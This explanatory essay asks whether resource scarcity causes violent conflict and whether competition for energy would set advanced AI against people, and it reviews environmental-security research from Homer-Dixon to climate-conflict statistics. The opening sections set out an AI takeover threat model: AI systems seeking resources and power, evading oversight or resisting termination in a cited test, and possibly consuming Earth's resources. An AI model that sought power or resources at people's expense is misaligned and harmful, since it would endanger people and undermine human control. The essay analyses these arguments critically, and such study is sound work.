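# Does resource scarcity cause conflict, and would it set AI against people?

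## The argument from scarcity to conflict with AI

Resource scarcity is a shortage of something useful, such as water, farmland or electricity, relative to how much people or other agents want. Scholars have long disagreed about whether it leads to violence. The field of environmental security studies whether environmental change and shortage threaten people and states. *The Many Faces of Environmental Security* (Selby, Daoust and colleagues, 2024) dates the term to the late 1980s and early 1990s, and still finds the evidence linking environmental change to violent conflict thin or inconsistent.

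The same question has since entered the debate about artificial intelligence. Some researchers expect that AI systems far more capable than people will need the same finite resources as people, above all energy, and that the two will clash over them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants an international halt to building superintelligent AI, makes this case more bluntly than most. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) argues that more resources and control make almost any goal easier to reach, which sets powerful goal-directed systems "in direct conflict with humans for resources and control".

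Spelled out, the argument from scarcity to conflict has four premises:

1. Capable AI systems will seek resources without a natural limit.
2. These are resources that people need, and there is not enough for both.
3. When rivals lack enough for both, violent conflict becomes likely.
4. People would lose that conflict.

An argument like this is a threat model, meaning a detailed account of who could cause a harm, why, and by what steps. It holds only if all its premises are true. Someone who gave each of the four premises an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the whole argument about 41 per cent. A false premise would rule out this route to disaster but not any others.

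### What each premise claims

Premise 1 is about power-seeking, which means acquiring resources, influence or freedom from interference as a means to other goals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) stresses that the term does not refer to robots that want to dominate anyone. Whatever a system is trying to achieve, it tends to do better if it keeps running, keeps its options open and has more resources. The thesis that the same means are useful for very different goals is called instrumental convergence.

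People who test AI systems use a narrower definition. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) count behaviour as power-seeking only when a system tries to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what its task requires. They put AI models in charge of a simulated Linux computer, set the minimum resources and permissions for each job, and looked for anything beyond that, such as diverting computing time from other programs. A model that asks for a bigger server because the job needs one is therefore seeking power only on the wide definition. The corrected rates of power-seeking across seven leading models ranged from 0 to about 5 per cent. Premise 1 is about much more capable systems, and it claims more than either definition requires, since a system can take more than its task needs and still stop at some point.

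Premise 2 is that AI takes resources at people's expense. MIRI's list of things that both people and AI could use includes air, sunlight, water and food, all of which are matter or energy that an AI could use for something else. The resource that AI developers compete for today is compute, the computing power that AI systems need for training and operation. Compute is supplied by chips and electricity, and it begins to overlap with human needs because the power stations behind it also heat homes.

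Scarcity can create a clash of interests between an AI and people even if the AI's goals are not hostile to human ones. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives the example of one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Their goals are compatible, since everything could be a red cube. But if each project might fail for lack of energy, the two are probably at odds. This kind of clash arises only when there is a shortage.

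Premise 4 depends on the expected difference in ability between AI and people. MIRI suggests picturing superintelligent AI as at least a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. It compares the likely outcome to a 21st-century army meeting an 11th-century one.

Research on human conflict bears mainly on premise 3, the step from shortage to violence. The history of war provides a great deal of evidence about what rivals do when resources are short, but none about how much electricity an AI would seek or how well it would fight. Writers on AI already use human conflict as a comparison. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein liken the competition between people and misaligned AI systems, those pursuing goals that people do not want, to the present competition between nations with incompatible goals, and warn that competition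 with AI could also turn violent.

The comparison also leads to the main objection, which is that most conflicts do not end in war. The philosopher Simon Goldstein makes this point in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), where he describes AI and humanity as two powerful parties "vying for control of scarce resources." Fighting takes lives and destroys some of what the parties are fighting over, so both would do better to agree on a division. Researchers who use the bargaining model of war start from this point and look for what stops rivals from making such a deal. Goldstein is fairly worried because he thinks these obstacles would be unusually large between people and AI, not because of scarcity alone.

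There is some tension between premises 3 and 4. Goldstein considers only AI systems with roughly human-level power, because strategic models of war don't apply when one side is vastly stronger, as when people step on ant-hills. MIRI describes the end of humanity as that kind of lopsided event, comparing it to builders who don't concern themselves with the crabgrass on a construction site. So does the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. According to its page *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, the most likely outcome is that an AI "consumes the Earth for resources", causing human extinction in the process. The more certain it is that people would lose, the less the event resembles a war between rivals and the less we can learn about it from human wars.

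Other threat models don't rely on premise 3. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) sets out a well-known argument in six steps: powerful planning systems become feasible; there are strong incentives to build them; safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive; some of the unsafe ones seek power in damaging ways; this power-seeking grows until people are permanently disempowered; and that is a catastrophe. None of the six is a claim that scarcity causes war. Evidence that people seldom fight over scarce resources would therefore seriously weaken the four-premise argument but barely affect Carlsmith's.

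### Kinds of scarcity

Whether there is "not enough for both" depends on what "enough" means. In *Scarcity and Abundance Revisited*, a review of research up to about 2010, Mildner, Lauster and Wodni complain that scholars define scarcity differently and so cannot compare their results. The basic distinction is between absolute and relative scarcity. A resource is absolutely scarce when there is too little of it for everyone to survive and nothing can replace it. Thomas Malthus described this kind of scarcity in 1798 when he wrote that population grows faster than the food supply. Relative scarcity is much more common. It occurs when substitutes exist but cost something, or when there is plenty in total but some people cannot get it. Mildner and colleagues think relative scarcity matters more for conflict, since few resources apart from land and water are irreplaceable.

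A shortage can come from falling supply, as when soil erodes or a fishery collapses; from rising demand, because there are more people or each of them wants more; or from unequal distribution, even if supply and demand don't change. The political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon built a theory of environmental scarcity and violence on these three sources. Cameroon is a useful example of the third. Mildner and colleagues cite work there by Quentin Gausset, who found that farmers and herders can fight even where population density is low, because they use the same land differently and have different systems of management and justice.

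Computing power, or compute, can be scarce even while its supply grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models AI development with a stock of compute that keeps rising whatever a company does, but research to make systems more capable and research to make them safer use the same chips. At full speed, the modelled company gives half its compute to capability research and 5 per cent to safety research. Compute is scarce in the relative sense because every chip-hour has a rival use, and this kind of scarcity can exist without violence or a threat to anyone's survival.

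### From competition to war

"Conflict" is an even looser word, and switching between its meanings causes much confusion. Two firms bidding for the same electricity are competing. If one challenges the other's contract in court, they have a dispute. Someone who steals copper cable from a substation commits a crime. Armed conflict is organised violence between groups, and war is armed conflict on a large scale. Premise 3 is about violence, so even bitter competition and disputes are not evidence for it.

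The Heidelberg Institute for International Conflict Research uses "conflict" for any sustained clash of interests over national values between organised parties, even a peaceful one, and grades each from 1 to 5. According to Mildner and colleagues, its survey for 2010 listed 363 conflicts. Resources were at issue in 80 of these and were the sole issue in seven. Of the 25 resource conflicts inside African countries, ten were in the two non-violent grades, and one was a war. An author could use the same survey to argue that resource conflict is common, by citing the 80, or that it is rare, by citing the single war.

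Most statistical work on conflict relies on the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) at Uppsala University in Sweden. UCDP counts a dispute over government or territory as an armed conflict when fighting between two parties, at least one of them the government of a state, causes at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. A conflict with at least 1,000 such deaths in a year is a war. UCDP separately counts non-state conflict, where neither side is a government, and one-sided violence, where a government or an organised group deliberately kills civilians. The distinction between conflict and crime is unclear here, since UCDP counts fighting between Mexican drug cartels as non-state conflict. Uppsala University's *UCDP: record number of conflicts between states* (2026) reports 65 conflicts involving states in 2025, the most since the series began in 1946. Of these, 13 were wars and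 eight were between states.

These rules have consequences for anyone studying scarcity. Water, oil and pasture are not on the list of things an armed conflict can be about, so a fight over a river enters the main count as a fight over territory or government, or does not enter it. A clash that kills twenty people in December and twenty more in January falls below the line in both years. Mildner and colleagues add that governments take part less often in conflicts over scarce resources than in those over abundant ones, and a dataset that requires a government on one side will tend to miss them. Selby and colleagues make a similar complaint about low-level violence and about states' repression of their own people. (A war with AI would have trouble getting in at all, because UCDP's non-state parties are groups of people. Goldstein uses "war" for any large-scale, violent and sustained conflict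 in pursuit of a goal.)

Other datasets use different criteria. Our World in Data's *How major sources collect data on conflicts and conflict deaths* compares several. The Correlates of War project, an American effort with data going back to 1816, requires 1,000 deaths for a war and counts combatants who die of disease and starvation as well as those who die fighting. UCDP includes civilians but leaves out deaths from disease and starvation because they are hard to identify. Its figures will therefore understate the deaths from a siege that kills mainly by hunger. A companion dataset from Correlates of War, on disputes between states, includes threats of force in which nobody died.

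The choice of death threshold can reverse a finding. In a 1998 study summarised by Mildner and colleagues, Wenche Hauge and Tanja Ellingsen compared environmental conditions with domestic conflict from 1980 to 1992. Land degradation was associated with more conflict at both the 25-death and the 1,000-death threshold, but deforestation and lack of fresh water were associated with it only at the lower one. The opposite happened in later work on temperature in Africa, where one team found a link with civil wars above 1,000 deaths a year that did not hold up when Halvard Buhaug added smaller conflicts. There is no correct threshold, but the higher one seems more relevant to premise 3 because the argument is about a struggle that people lose as a species.

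### Cause, trigger and correlate

A finding that holds at every threshold may still identify only a trigger or a correlate of conflict rather than a cause. Suppose two villages share a well. A landowner fences it and lets only one village in, and resentment builds for three years. Then, in a hot week, a guard beats a boy at the gate, and people die in the fighting that night. The fence is a cause, because without it the villages would probably have stayed at peace. The beating is a trigger. It explains why the fighting began that night, but in a calmer place it would have led only to a complaint. Sales of cold drinks, which also rose that week, are a correlate, because they rise and fall with the violence but don't affect it.

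Scarcity's role is harder to identify in real cases. Selby and colleagues note that environmental change may take years or decades to affect security, and that it works through many intermediate steps. They add that researchers have tended to study violent places and neglect peaceful ones with the same shortages. The sociologist Jack Goldstone, in work that Mildner and colleagues review, concluded that long-term degradation alone had not produced large-scale violence since the 1970s, and that scarcity more often contributed to it in places that were already unstable.

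Premise 3 requires scarcity to be a fairly strong cause of conflict. If shortages mostly set off fights between parties who were already close to fighting, an energy shortage would matter much less than whatever had brought people and AI systems close to fighting. If scarcity were only correlated with violence, building more power stations would do nothing to prevent it.

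## Homer-Dixon's theory of environmental scarcity and its critics

The best-known argument that scarcity causes violence, rather than just correlating with it, comes from Thomas Homer-Dixon. In the early 1990s he co-directed a three-year project in which thirty researchers from ten countries studied violence in places short of land, water, forests or fish. *Environmental Scarcities and Violent Conflict* (Homer-Dixon, 1994) set out the resulting theory, which he expanded in a 1999 book, *Environment, Scarcity, and Violence*. In 1994 the journalist Robert Kaplan praised Homer-Dixon's work in a gloomy magazine article that, according to Dabelko, in *The Environmental Factor*, "electrified readers all the way to the White House".

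Critics often call the theory neo-Malthusian, after Malthus's claim that population outruns food, but the label only partly fits. Homer-Dixon expects growing populations to press on limited land, but he thinks societies can overcome this pressure if they have enough "ingenuity". By this he means new technology, such as grains that tolerate dry soil, and the markets, laws and research institutes that make it possible. He worries that poor countries need the most ingenuity and have the least, and that scarcity further reduces their supply of it by setting powerful groups against one another.

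### From scarce land to violence

The theory covers renewable resources and leaves out oil and minerals. Homer-Dixon calls scarcity supply-induced when it comes from falling supply, demand-induced when it comes from rising demand, and structural when it comes from unequal distribution. He thinks degradation and population growth do the most harm when they interact with unequal distribution, and he describes two common ways this happens.

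Homer-Dixon uses the term resource capture for cases where a powerful group changes the rules in its own favour as a resource runs short and the population grows. His example is the valley of the Senegal River, which separates Senegal from Mauritania. In the 1970s, drought and the fear of food shortages led governments in the region to seek money for two dams, partly to expand irrigation. Land values along the river rose sharply in anticipation of the dams. Mauritania's elite, mainly white Moors, then rewrote the land law so that black Africans lost the right to farm, herd and fish on the Mauritanian bank. In the spring of 1989, Mauritanians killed Senegalese farmers in the valley, and ethnic violence broke out in both countries. Several hundred people died, and rioters in Senegal destroyed almost all of the 17,000 shops that Moors owned there. The Mauritanian government responded by declaring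 the black Mauritanians along the river to be Senegalese, seizing their property and expelling about 70,000 of them.

The other pattern is ecological marginalization, in which inequality and population growth push poor people onto fragile land that they then damage. In the Philippines a small elite owned most of the good lowland. The population was growing by 2.5 to 3 per cent a year, and the large farms could not employ everyone. Millions of people moved to steep hillsides and cleared the forest with fire. Erosion could exceed 300 tonnes of soil per hectare a year, ten to twenty times what the land could sustain. Harvests fell as a result, and the settlers cleared more forest. In the 1970s and 1980s the communist New People's Army found many recruits among them.

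In both countries, scarcity led to violence only indirectly. In Homer-Dixon's model, it first makes people poorer, drives some of them to migrate, and weakens the state. Governments have to pay for dams, fertiliser and cheap food for growing cities just as falling farm output reduces their revenue. He finds no clear correlation between poverty and conflict, and argues that poor people rebel only when they blame the authorities, have no effective peaceful way to complain, and belong to groups that can organise against a weakened state. He expects no uprising if a crisis hurts the opposition more than the government. Migrants without a state's support are more likely to suffer "silent misery and death" than to fight.

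Homer-Dixon's team began with the idea that shortages of renewable resources would cause wars between states, but found little evidence for it. Captured cropland or forest takes years to add to a country's power, and the countries that most need more land tend to be too poor to attack their neighbours. The team found better evidence that scarcity leads to ethnic conflict by causing migration. They estimated that land-hungry migrants from Bangladesh and their descendants had added at least 7 million people to the Indian state of Assam, bringing its population to 22 million. In 1983, during a bitter election there, members of the Lalung tribe killed nearly 1,700 Bengalis in the village of Nellie in five hours. Homer-Dixon claimed only partial support for the idea that scarcity leads to insurgency by increasing poverty and weakening institutions, because its effect on institutions needed more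 study.

Even if the whole theory is right, it gives limited support to the premise that rivals are likely to fight when there isn't enough for both. The violence it describes takes place inside poor countries and depends on weak governments. Resource capture is the nearest parallel to the argument about AI, since a strong party takes a scarce resource from a weak one. But Mauritania's elite gained the riverbank by writing a law and using an outbreak of violence as the occasion to enforce it, not by winning a battle.

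### Rwanda

Rwanda seemed to fit the theory well. Between April and August 1994, the army and allied militias led a campaign of murder that killed as many as 1 million people, mainly members of the Tutsi minority, and some commentators blamed overpopulation. Percival and Homer-Dixon (1996) examined that explanation in *Environmental Scarcity and Violent Conflict*.

Rwanda was under real land pressure, with about 290 people per square kilometre, or 422 excluding lakes, parks and forest reserves. Farming supported 90 per cent of the workforce, and half of it was on slopes steeper than 10 per cent. Until the early 1980s farmers had kept food production ahead of population growth, mostly by ploughing new land and resting their fields less, but then the new land ran out. Over the following decade total farm output rose by about 10 per cent, but output per person fell by nearly 20 per cent, and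 Rwanda went from one of the three best performers in sub-Saharan Africa to one of the worst. In 1989 crop failures left 300,000 people in need of food aid.

Percival and Homer-Dixon asked whether this hardship had led to the killing. For that to be true, people must have been getting poorer, they must have resented it, and those who resented it must have taken part in the violence. The evidence supported only the first two. Scarcity was worst in the south-west, and the political opposition was based in the south, yet the area stayed fairly quiet for the first few weeks. Mass killing began there when militias arrived from the north, and there were many reports that they and local officials forced peasants to join in. Hostility to Tutsi also seems to have been stronger among educated Hutu, whom the land shortage hurt least.

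Percival and Homer-Dixon put more weight on a peace agreement than on scarcity. In 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front, a mainly Tutsi rebel army, invaded from Uganda, and in the Arusha Accords of 1993 the government agreed to share power with it. Under the accords, many officials would have lost their posts, and the army, which had grown from 5,000 to 35,000 soldiers in two years, would have shrunk. Percival and Homer-Dixon argue that members of this threatened elite organised the genocide to keep control of the state. Scarcity had weakened the government and added to rural discontent, but so had civil war, falling coffee prices and the austerity that foreign lenders demanded. They conclude that scarcity played "at most a limited, aggravating role".

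This verdict is more credible because Homer-Dixon, who developed the theory, is one of its two authors. The two also admit that scarcity's contribution would have appeared powerful if they had looked only at scarcity and its social effects.

*Land Relations under Unbearable Stress* (1998), by the economists Catherine André and Jean-Philippe Platteau, describes a crowded district in north-western Rwanda in the years before the genocide. Farms were tiny and getting smaller. Poor families sold plots to survive, often to neighbours who had income from outside farming, and parents and children, and brothers, quarrelled over land. Nearly everyone in the district was Hutu, so hatred of Tutsi should have caused few deaths, but about 5 per cent of the people died, and the victims included Hutu with unusually large holdings. André and Platteau suspected that some villagers had used the chaos to settle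 scores and redistribute land.

Percival and Homer-Dixon had treated unequal landholding as a minor problem, citing a national Gini coefficient of 0.26 on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). They had also described the north-west as better off than the south. The village study suggests that these averages hid severe local shortages. In *Leave None to Claim the Land* (2012), Marijke Verpoorten later compared almost 1,300 small administrative areas and found a similar pattern, with more Tutsi deaths where the population was dense and young men had little chance of acquiring land.

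These findings are compatible with the 1996 conclusion. A shortage of land may help explain why the killing was worse in some places and why certain people died, without explaining why it began. The evidence still points to war and a struggle for power as the national cause. The Rwandan case doesn't support the step from scarcity to war, because it doesn't show that a shortage can make peaceful rivals fight.

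### The trouble with studying only violent places

The Norwegian peace researcher Nils Petter Gleditsch thought most of the field had more basic flaws. In *Armed Conflict and the Environment* (1998), he listed nine common problems, among them that researchers neglected political and economic causes, offered predictions as evidence, and chose cases because violence had occurred in them.

A hypothetical example shows why this last habit is a problem. Imagine 50 countries with a severe land shortage and 50 without, where ten in each group have a civil war. Scarcity then makes no difference to the risk. But a researcher who studies only the ten violent countries that are short of land will find hungry farmers and struggling governments in every one, and could write a convincing history connecting them to the war. To discover the mistake, someone would have to look at the 40 countries that had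 the same shortage and stayed at peace.

Schwartz, Deligiannis and Homer-Dixon (2000), in *The Environment and Violent Conflict*, reply that they chose violent cases on purpose. They distinguish a causal effect (how much a change in scarcity alters the probability of violence) from a causal mechanism (the steps in between). Statistical comparisons can measure the effect but reveal little about the steps. Process tracing, which follows events closely within one case, can reveal the steps but not the size of the effect. They argue that a young field should start with mechanisms, because otherwise researchers won't know what to measure. No one would have discovered resource capture from national statistics, for example. A careful researcher can also test rival explanations within a single case, as Percival and Homer-Dixon did.

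This is a good defence of the modest claim that scarcity sometimes helps to cause violence, which one well-documented case is enough to show. Schwartz and colleagues say that the Toronto researchers never claimed to know how powerful scarcity was compared with other causes. But Homer-Dixon had predicted that such conflicts would become more common as scarcities worsened, which is a claim about the size of an effect. He also warned that environmental pressure might break up China, which has not happened.

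Schwartz and colleagues compare their work to research on smoking, where scientists took decades to find out exactly how tobacco causes cancer. The comparison doesn't help them much, because doctors already had overwhelming evidence that smokers got more cancer when they were looking for the mechanism. Homer-Dixon had plausible mechanisms but no evidence yet that countries with greater scarcity had more wars. The argument about AI needs evidence that scarcity makes conflict more common, because it holds that a shortage would be likely to lead to violence, not just that it could.

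Gleditsch also complained that some models were too large and complex to test. Schwartz and colleagues accept that scarcity is neither necessary nor sufficient for conflict, but they see it as part of a combination of factors that is sufficient. Similarly, a short circuit burns a house down only if something flammable is nearby, and other houses burn for other reasons. This view is philosophically reasonable but hard to test, because ten factors that can each be present or absent form 1,024 combinations, and there are only about 200 countries. Schwartz and colleagues answer that dropping factors to simplify a model can produce false results if those factors are correlated with scarcity. Both sides have a point, which is one reason the dispute lasted so long.

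### Shortage or control?

Political ecologists, who study how power and wealth shape the use of nature, object to the concept of environmental scarcity itself. Two of them, Nancy Lee Peluso and Michael Watts, argue that Homer-Dixon's account starts too late. Deligiannis (2010), in *The Evolution of Environment-Conflict Research*, reports their view that an emphasis on scarce resources "occludes the real sources of such problems/conflicts". They think the main question is how some people came to control the land and exclude others. In the Senegal valley, this approach would start with the Moorish elite's power to write the law and treat the black farmers' shortage as a result of it. E-International Relations' *Environmental Conflict* likewise traces the violence there to the politics of the years after independence, when Mauritania's rulers built a national identity around the Moors and excluded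 the black minority.

The choice of starting point affects the remedy. Better seeds and family planning should reduce the danger if too many people are sharing too little land, but if a few families own the land, a better harvest may only make them richer. Distribution also matters to the premise that there will not be enough for both AI and people, since whether a household runs short of electricity depends partly on who else has the right to buy it.

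Gleditsch objects to the definition for a different reason. If unequal distribution counts as scarcity, a revolt against landlords becomes evidence that scarcity causes violence, even in a year of good harvests. He would restrict the term to shortages of supply and excess demand. Schwartz and colleagues answer that unequal shares matter only because the total is limited, and that the three sources of scarcity were entangled in every case they studied. If so, we cannot tell from their cases how much violence a physical shortage alone would cause.

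Defenders of Homer-Dixon's theory have a strong reply to the claim that politics explains everything. Bad government didn't determine the depth of the soil in the Philippine hills or make coastal aquifers vulnerable to seawater. Some damage also outlasts the people who caused it. By the early 1990s, forest covered less than 2 per cent of Haiti, and erosion had ruined much of the farmland beyond what farmers could repair. Even an excellent government would have inherited that shortage. Scarcity can also change who holds power, as resource capture shows, by giving an elite a reason to seize what is left.

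Deligiannis, who had worked with Homer-Dixon, concedes that the Toronto group did little to explain how inequality arises. He also seems right to warn political ecologists against the opposite error of treating nature as only a backdrop for politics. Neither side has a way to divide responsibility between the shortage and the people who profit from it, and in most of these cases such a division may not exist.

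### The first comparisons across countries

Hauge and Ellingsen (1998) answered the objection about case selection by studying every country, including peaceful ones. Their paper, *Beyond Environmental Scarcity*, is the study whose results for forests and fresh water depended on the death threshold. It controlled for factors such as economic development and the type of political regime.

Deforestation, land degradation and scarce fresh water were all associated with a higher risk of conflict, both alone and in combination with dense population, which supported Homer-Dixon's theory. But economic and political conditions predicted conflict better than scarcity did, and military spending better predicted how severe a conflict became.

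Ten years later, Theisen (2008), in *Blood and Soil?*, tried to reproduce the earlier findings on population density, soil, forests and water, but could not reproduce several of them. Only a high level of land degradation still raised the risk of civil conflict significantly, and he advised caution even about that. Poverty, political instability and dependence on fuel exports still predicted conflict.

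Both studies find some link between degraded land and conflict, and both find that poverty and politics matter more. They differ over deforestation, water and crowding, where Hauge and Ellingsen found an added risk and Theisen found none that he could distinguish from chance. The added risk was probably a fragile result, since it disappeared when Theisen repeated the analysis, and Deligiannis describes the environmental data in this line of research as relatively crude. By 2014 the wider literature tended to support Theisen. Koubi, Spilker and colleagues (2014) reviewed it in *Do Natural Resources Matter for Interstate and Intrastate Armed Conflict?* and judged the support for the scarcity argument "rather weak".

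Scarcity could still cause conflict despite the weak support for the theory. A national figure can't show that scarcity is severe in one valley and mild in the next, as the village study in Rwanda showed. A worldwide average can also hide an effect that exists only in poor and badly governed countries, which is where Homer-Dixon expected to find it. Theisen himself recommended studying smaller, more local conflicts, and the distribution of resources as well as their scarcity.

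## Heat, drought and violence: what the statistics show

Better data on soil and water would not have settled Theisen's disagreement with Hauge and Ellingsen. Countries that are short of farmland also differ from other countries in wealth, government and history, and nobody can measure all of these differences. Over the past two decades, many researchers have therefore turned to the weather. Governments and rebel armies don't control it, so researchers can compare a place in a hot or dry year with the same place in an ordinary one. Researchers still disagree about how much the weather matters, and an effect of weather may not be an effect of scarcity.

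### Comparing a place with itself

A district that averages 28°C might have fighting in one year out of five, while another that averages 20°C has it in one year out of fifty. Heat might explain the difference, but so might poverty, or a smuggling route through the warmer district. A researcher can address this by comparing hot and cool years within the warmer district. If it has fighting in 25 per cent of its hot years and 15 per cent of its cool ones, poverty and smuggling are unlikely explanations, because they were present in both. Something else, such as a crash in world coffee prices, could still have caused the extra fighting in the hot years. With data on many districts, the researcher can subtract any change in fighting that was common to all of them in the same year.

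The standard regression makes both adjustments at once:

conflictᵢₜ = β × weatherᵢₜ + μᵢ + θₜ + εᵢₜ

In words, conflict in place *i* in year *t* is the sum of the effect of that year's weather, whatever is permanently different about the place (μ), whatever happened everywhere that year (θ), and an unexplained remainder (ε). Statisticians call μ and θ fixed effects. Researchers want to find β, the change in conflict when the weather departs by one unit from what is normal for that place.

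The equation deliberately leaves out income, democracy and other well-known predictors of war. If drought causes war by making farmers poor, a regression that holds income constant removes the effect it is supposed to measure, and β comes out near zero. It would be the same mistake to test whether smoking kills by comparing only smokers and non-smokers with equally healthy lungs.

The method measures what happens when the weather is unusual for a month or a year, so its results may not apply to lasting shortages. If a region dries out permanently, farmers may irrigate, plant different crops or leave, and the effect on violence could be smaller than β implies. It could also be larger, if stored grain gets farmers through one bad year but runs out by the fifth. The regression also doesn't identify the mechanism, since β combines every route by which weather might affect violence.

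*Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (Mach, Kraan and colleagues, 2019) raises two more problems. First, a hot year might bring forward a war that would have started anyway. β would then reflect the timing of wars rather than their number, and weather would be a trigger, like the beating at the well. Second, the method suits causes that vary from year to year, such as temperature. A state's weakness or a history of ethnic inequality changes slowly, so researchers cannot estimate its effect as cleanly, which makes it hard to compare with the effect of a drought.

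The usual form of the equation also assumes that weather has the same effect everywhere. Earlier researchers had used monthly data from the 18 regions of Somalia between 1997 and 2009 to link heat and drought to fighting. Palandri, Concha Larrauri and colleagues tested the assumption on the same data in *A Multilevel Bayesian Approach to Climate-Fueled Migration and Conflict*. The standard regression assumes that its errors follow a bell curve, which fits badly when most months have few violent events or none. With a model designed for counts of rare events, the effects of temperature and drought length were no longer statistically significant. Palandri and colleagues then let the effect differ between regions. Longer droughts were associated with more fighting in only a few southern regions, while elsewhere the estimates were negative or too uncertain to interpret. The data for the northern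 region of Awdal contained one violent event in 13 years.

### The argument over African civil wars

The best-known dispute in the field began in 2009, when the economist Marshall Burke and four colleagues reported that civil wars in sub-Saharan Africa were more common in hotter years. Their data covered 1981 to 2002, and they counted a country as at war in any year with more than 1,000 battle deaths. *Climate and Civil War* (Burke, Dykema and colleagues, 2010) reproduces the original result, that an extra degree Celsius raised the chance of war in the same year by 4.3 percentage points. Rainfall made no clear difference. The temperature estimate had a standard error of 2.2 points, so the plausible range runs from roughly zero to almost 9 points.

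Halvard Buhaug, a political scientist in Oslo, replied within a year in *Climate Not to Blame for African Civil Wars* (2010). He tried many other measures of heat, drought and civil war and concluded that climate was a poor predictor of armed conflict. He thought ethnic groups' exclusion from power, poor national economies and the collapse of the Cold War system explained Africa's civil wars better.

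*The Effects of Temperature on Political Violence* (Bollfrass and Shaver, 2015) summarises Buhaug's criticisms of the 2009 analysis. He argued that the analysis left out some relevant violence in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, and used too high a death threshold. It also covered two decades in which Africa happened to become both warmer and more violent, but after 2000 wars became less common while the warming continued. Buhaug also objected to the use of fixed effects for each country.

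Burke's team had the better argument on this last point. Hot countries in Africa tend to be poorer and less democratic than cool ones, and in a regression without fixed effects those differences can show up as an effect of heat. Buhaug had dropped the fixed effects in some tests, and in others he had added the previous year's income, which heat may itself reduce. When Burke's team put Buhaug's own climate data into their regression, the estimate rose from 4.3 to 6.3 points.

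But their reply also showed how narrow the finding was. With the threshold lowered to 25 deaths a year, the temperature effect fell to 1.4 points, with a standard error of 3.7. For 2003 to 2008, it was slightly negative and again indistinguishable from zero. They mention in a footnote that climate seems to have had little effect on civil wars outside Africa. *On Climate Variability and Civil War in Asia* later reported something similar, finding that both the direction and the size of climate effects in Asia changed with the research design.

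Burke's team argued that large wars matter most, and that a hot year could turn a small war into a large one by making poor farmers easier to recruit. They suggested that the effect had faded because Africa had changed. Average growth in income per person was about six times as high in 2003–2008 as in the two decades before, and governments had become more democratic. Both suggestions are plausible. But if growth and better government removed, within a few years, an effect estimated from two decades of data, then the link between heat and war depends on political and economic conditions, which was close to Buhaug's view.

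### Pooling the evidence

By 2013 there were enough studies for a meta-analysis, which combines results statistically and gives more weight to the precise ones. Solomon Hsiang, Burke and Edward Miguel gathered 60 studies, which used 45 sets of conflict data and covered periods from 10,000 BCE to the present. They accepted only studies that followed the same population over time, and reanalysed others to meet that standard. They expressed the weather in standard deviations, which measure how much it usually varies in a given place. If temperatures follow a bell curve, about one year in six is at least one standard deviation hotter than average. For each standard deviation towards hotter weather or more extreme rainfall, the median estimate was 4 per cent more violence between individuals and 14 per cent more conflict between groups.

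The three economists saw a "remarkable convergence" in the results, but many political scientists disagreed. In 2014 Buhaug and a large group of colleagues replied in *One effect to rule them all?*, objecting to how the economists had selected studies and to their pooling of unlike outcomes. After changing the analysis to meet some of these objections, they judged the evidence mixed and inconclusive.

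The objection to pooling is serious. Studies in this field have measured everything from assaults to the collapse of empires, and an average across them may not describe any one of them. For the same reason, Mach and colleagues restrict their assessment to organised armed conflict within countries, noting that the "drivers of suicide fundamentally differ from drivers of world wars". Hsiang and colleagues did separate violence between individuals from conflict between groups, and found a larger effect on the latter. But "conflict between groups" still covers both riots and civil wars. Studies that use the same African wars are also not independent tests, so 60 studies contain less information than 60 independent ones would.

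Researchers' choice of places to study is a further problem. Courtland Adams and colleagues reviewed the literature in 2018 and found that researchers had concentrated on places that were easy to study. They called this a streetlight effect, after the joke about a man who searches for his keys under a lamp because the light is better there. Researchers who examined only a few cases had also tended to pick places that already had conflict rather than those most exposed to climate change. Gleditsch had criticised the same habit in the first studies of environmental scarcity. Such choices distort the results less in regressions that cover every district on a continent, including peaceful ones, although a continent chosen for its wars is still an unusual sample.

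Estimates of heat's effect on conflict and violence have shrunk as researchers have gathered more evidence. In *Climate and Conflict* (2015), Burke, Hsiang and Miguel pooled 55 studies and found that a one-standard-deviation rise in temperature increased conflict between groups by 11.3 per cent and violence between individuals by 2.4 per cent. In *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict* (2024), they and Joel Ferguson repeated the analysis on a far larger sample. The average effects were smaller, but still meaningful in size and highly statistically significant.

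This kind of shrinkage is common in science, because small early studies with striking results are easier to publish than small studies that find nothing. But a link that still appears in a much larger sample is probably real, at least as an average over many kinds of violence. The disagreement now is more about how much it matters.

### What an 11 per cent increase means

How much a relative increase matters depends on the starting risk. Suppose a country has a 2 per cent chance of a civil war breaking out in an ordinary year, and the 2015 estimate of 11.3 per cent applies to such outbreaks. In a year one standard deviation hotter than normal, the chance would be 2 × 1.113, or about 2.23 per cent. Countries like this one would have about 22 outbreaks in 1,000 hot years, compared with about 20 in 1,000 ordinary years.

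| Chance of an outbreak in an ordinary year | Chance in a hot year | Extra outbreaks per 1,000 hot years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 0.11 per cent | 0.1 |
| 2 per cent | 2.23 per cent | 2.3 |
| 10 per cent | 11.13 per cent | 11.3 |

The same relative effect is therefore negligible in a stable country but a real concern in one already close to war. Even in the most dangerous of the three, heat accounts for only about a tenth of the risk in a hot year.

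Some authors also use "per cent" to mean percentage points, which measure an absolute change, as in Burke's African regression. In the original data, large wars were under way in roughly one country-year in ten, so an increase of 4.3 points took the risk from about 10 to about 14 per cent, a relative rise of more than 40 per cent. That looks far bigger than the figure from the meta-analysis, partly because it refers to a full degree of warming, which is much more than one standard deviation in most of tropical Africa, where temperatures vary little from year to year.

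Hsiang, Burke and Miguel noted in 2013 that inhabited places could warm by two to four standard deviations by 2050, and suggested that higher rates of conflict could be a large effect of climate change. Multiplying the estimates above by the warming expected this century treats a permanent shift as a run of unusually hot years and assumes that people will not adapt. It also assumes that β, the estimated effect of heat on conflict, will stay the same, although the effect Burke found in Africa disappeared after 2002.
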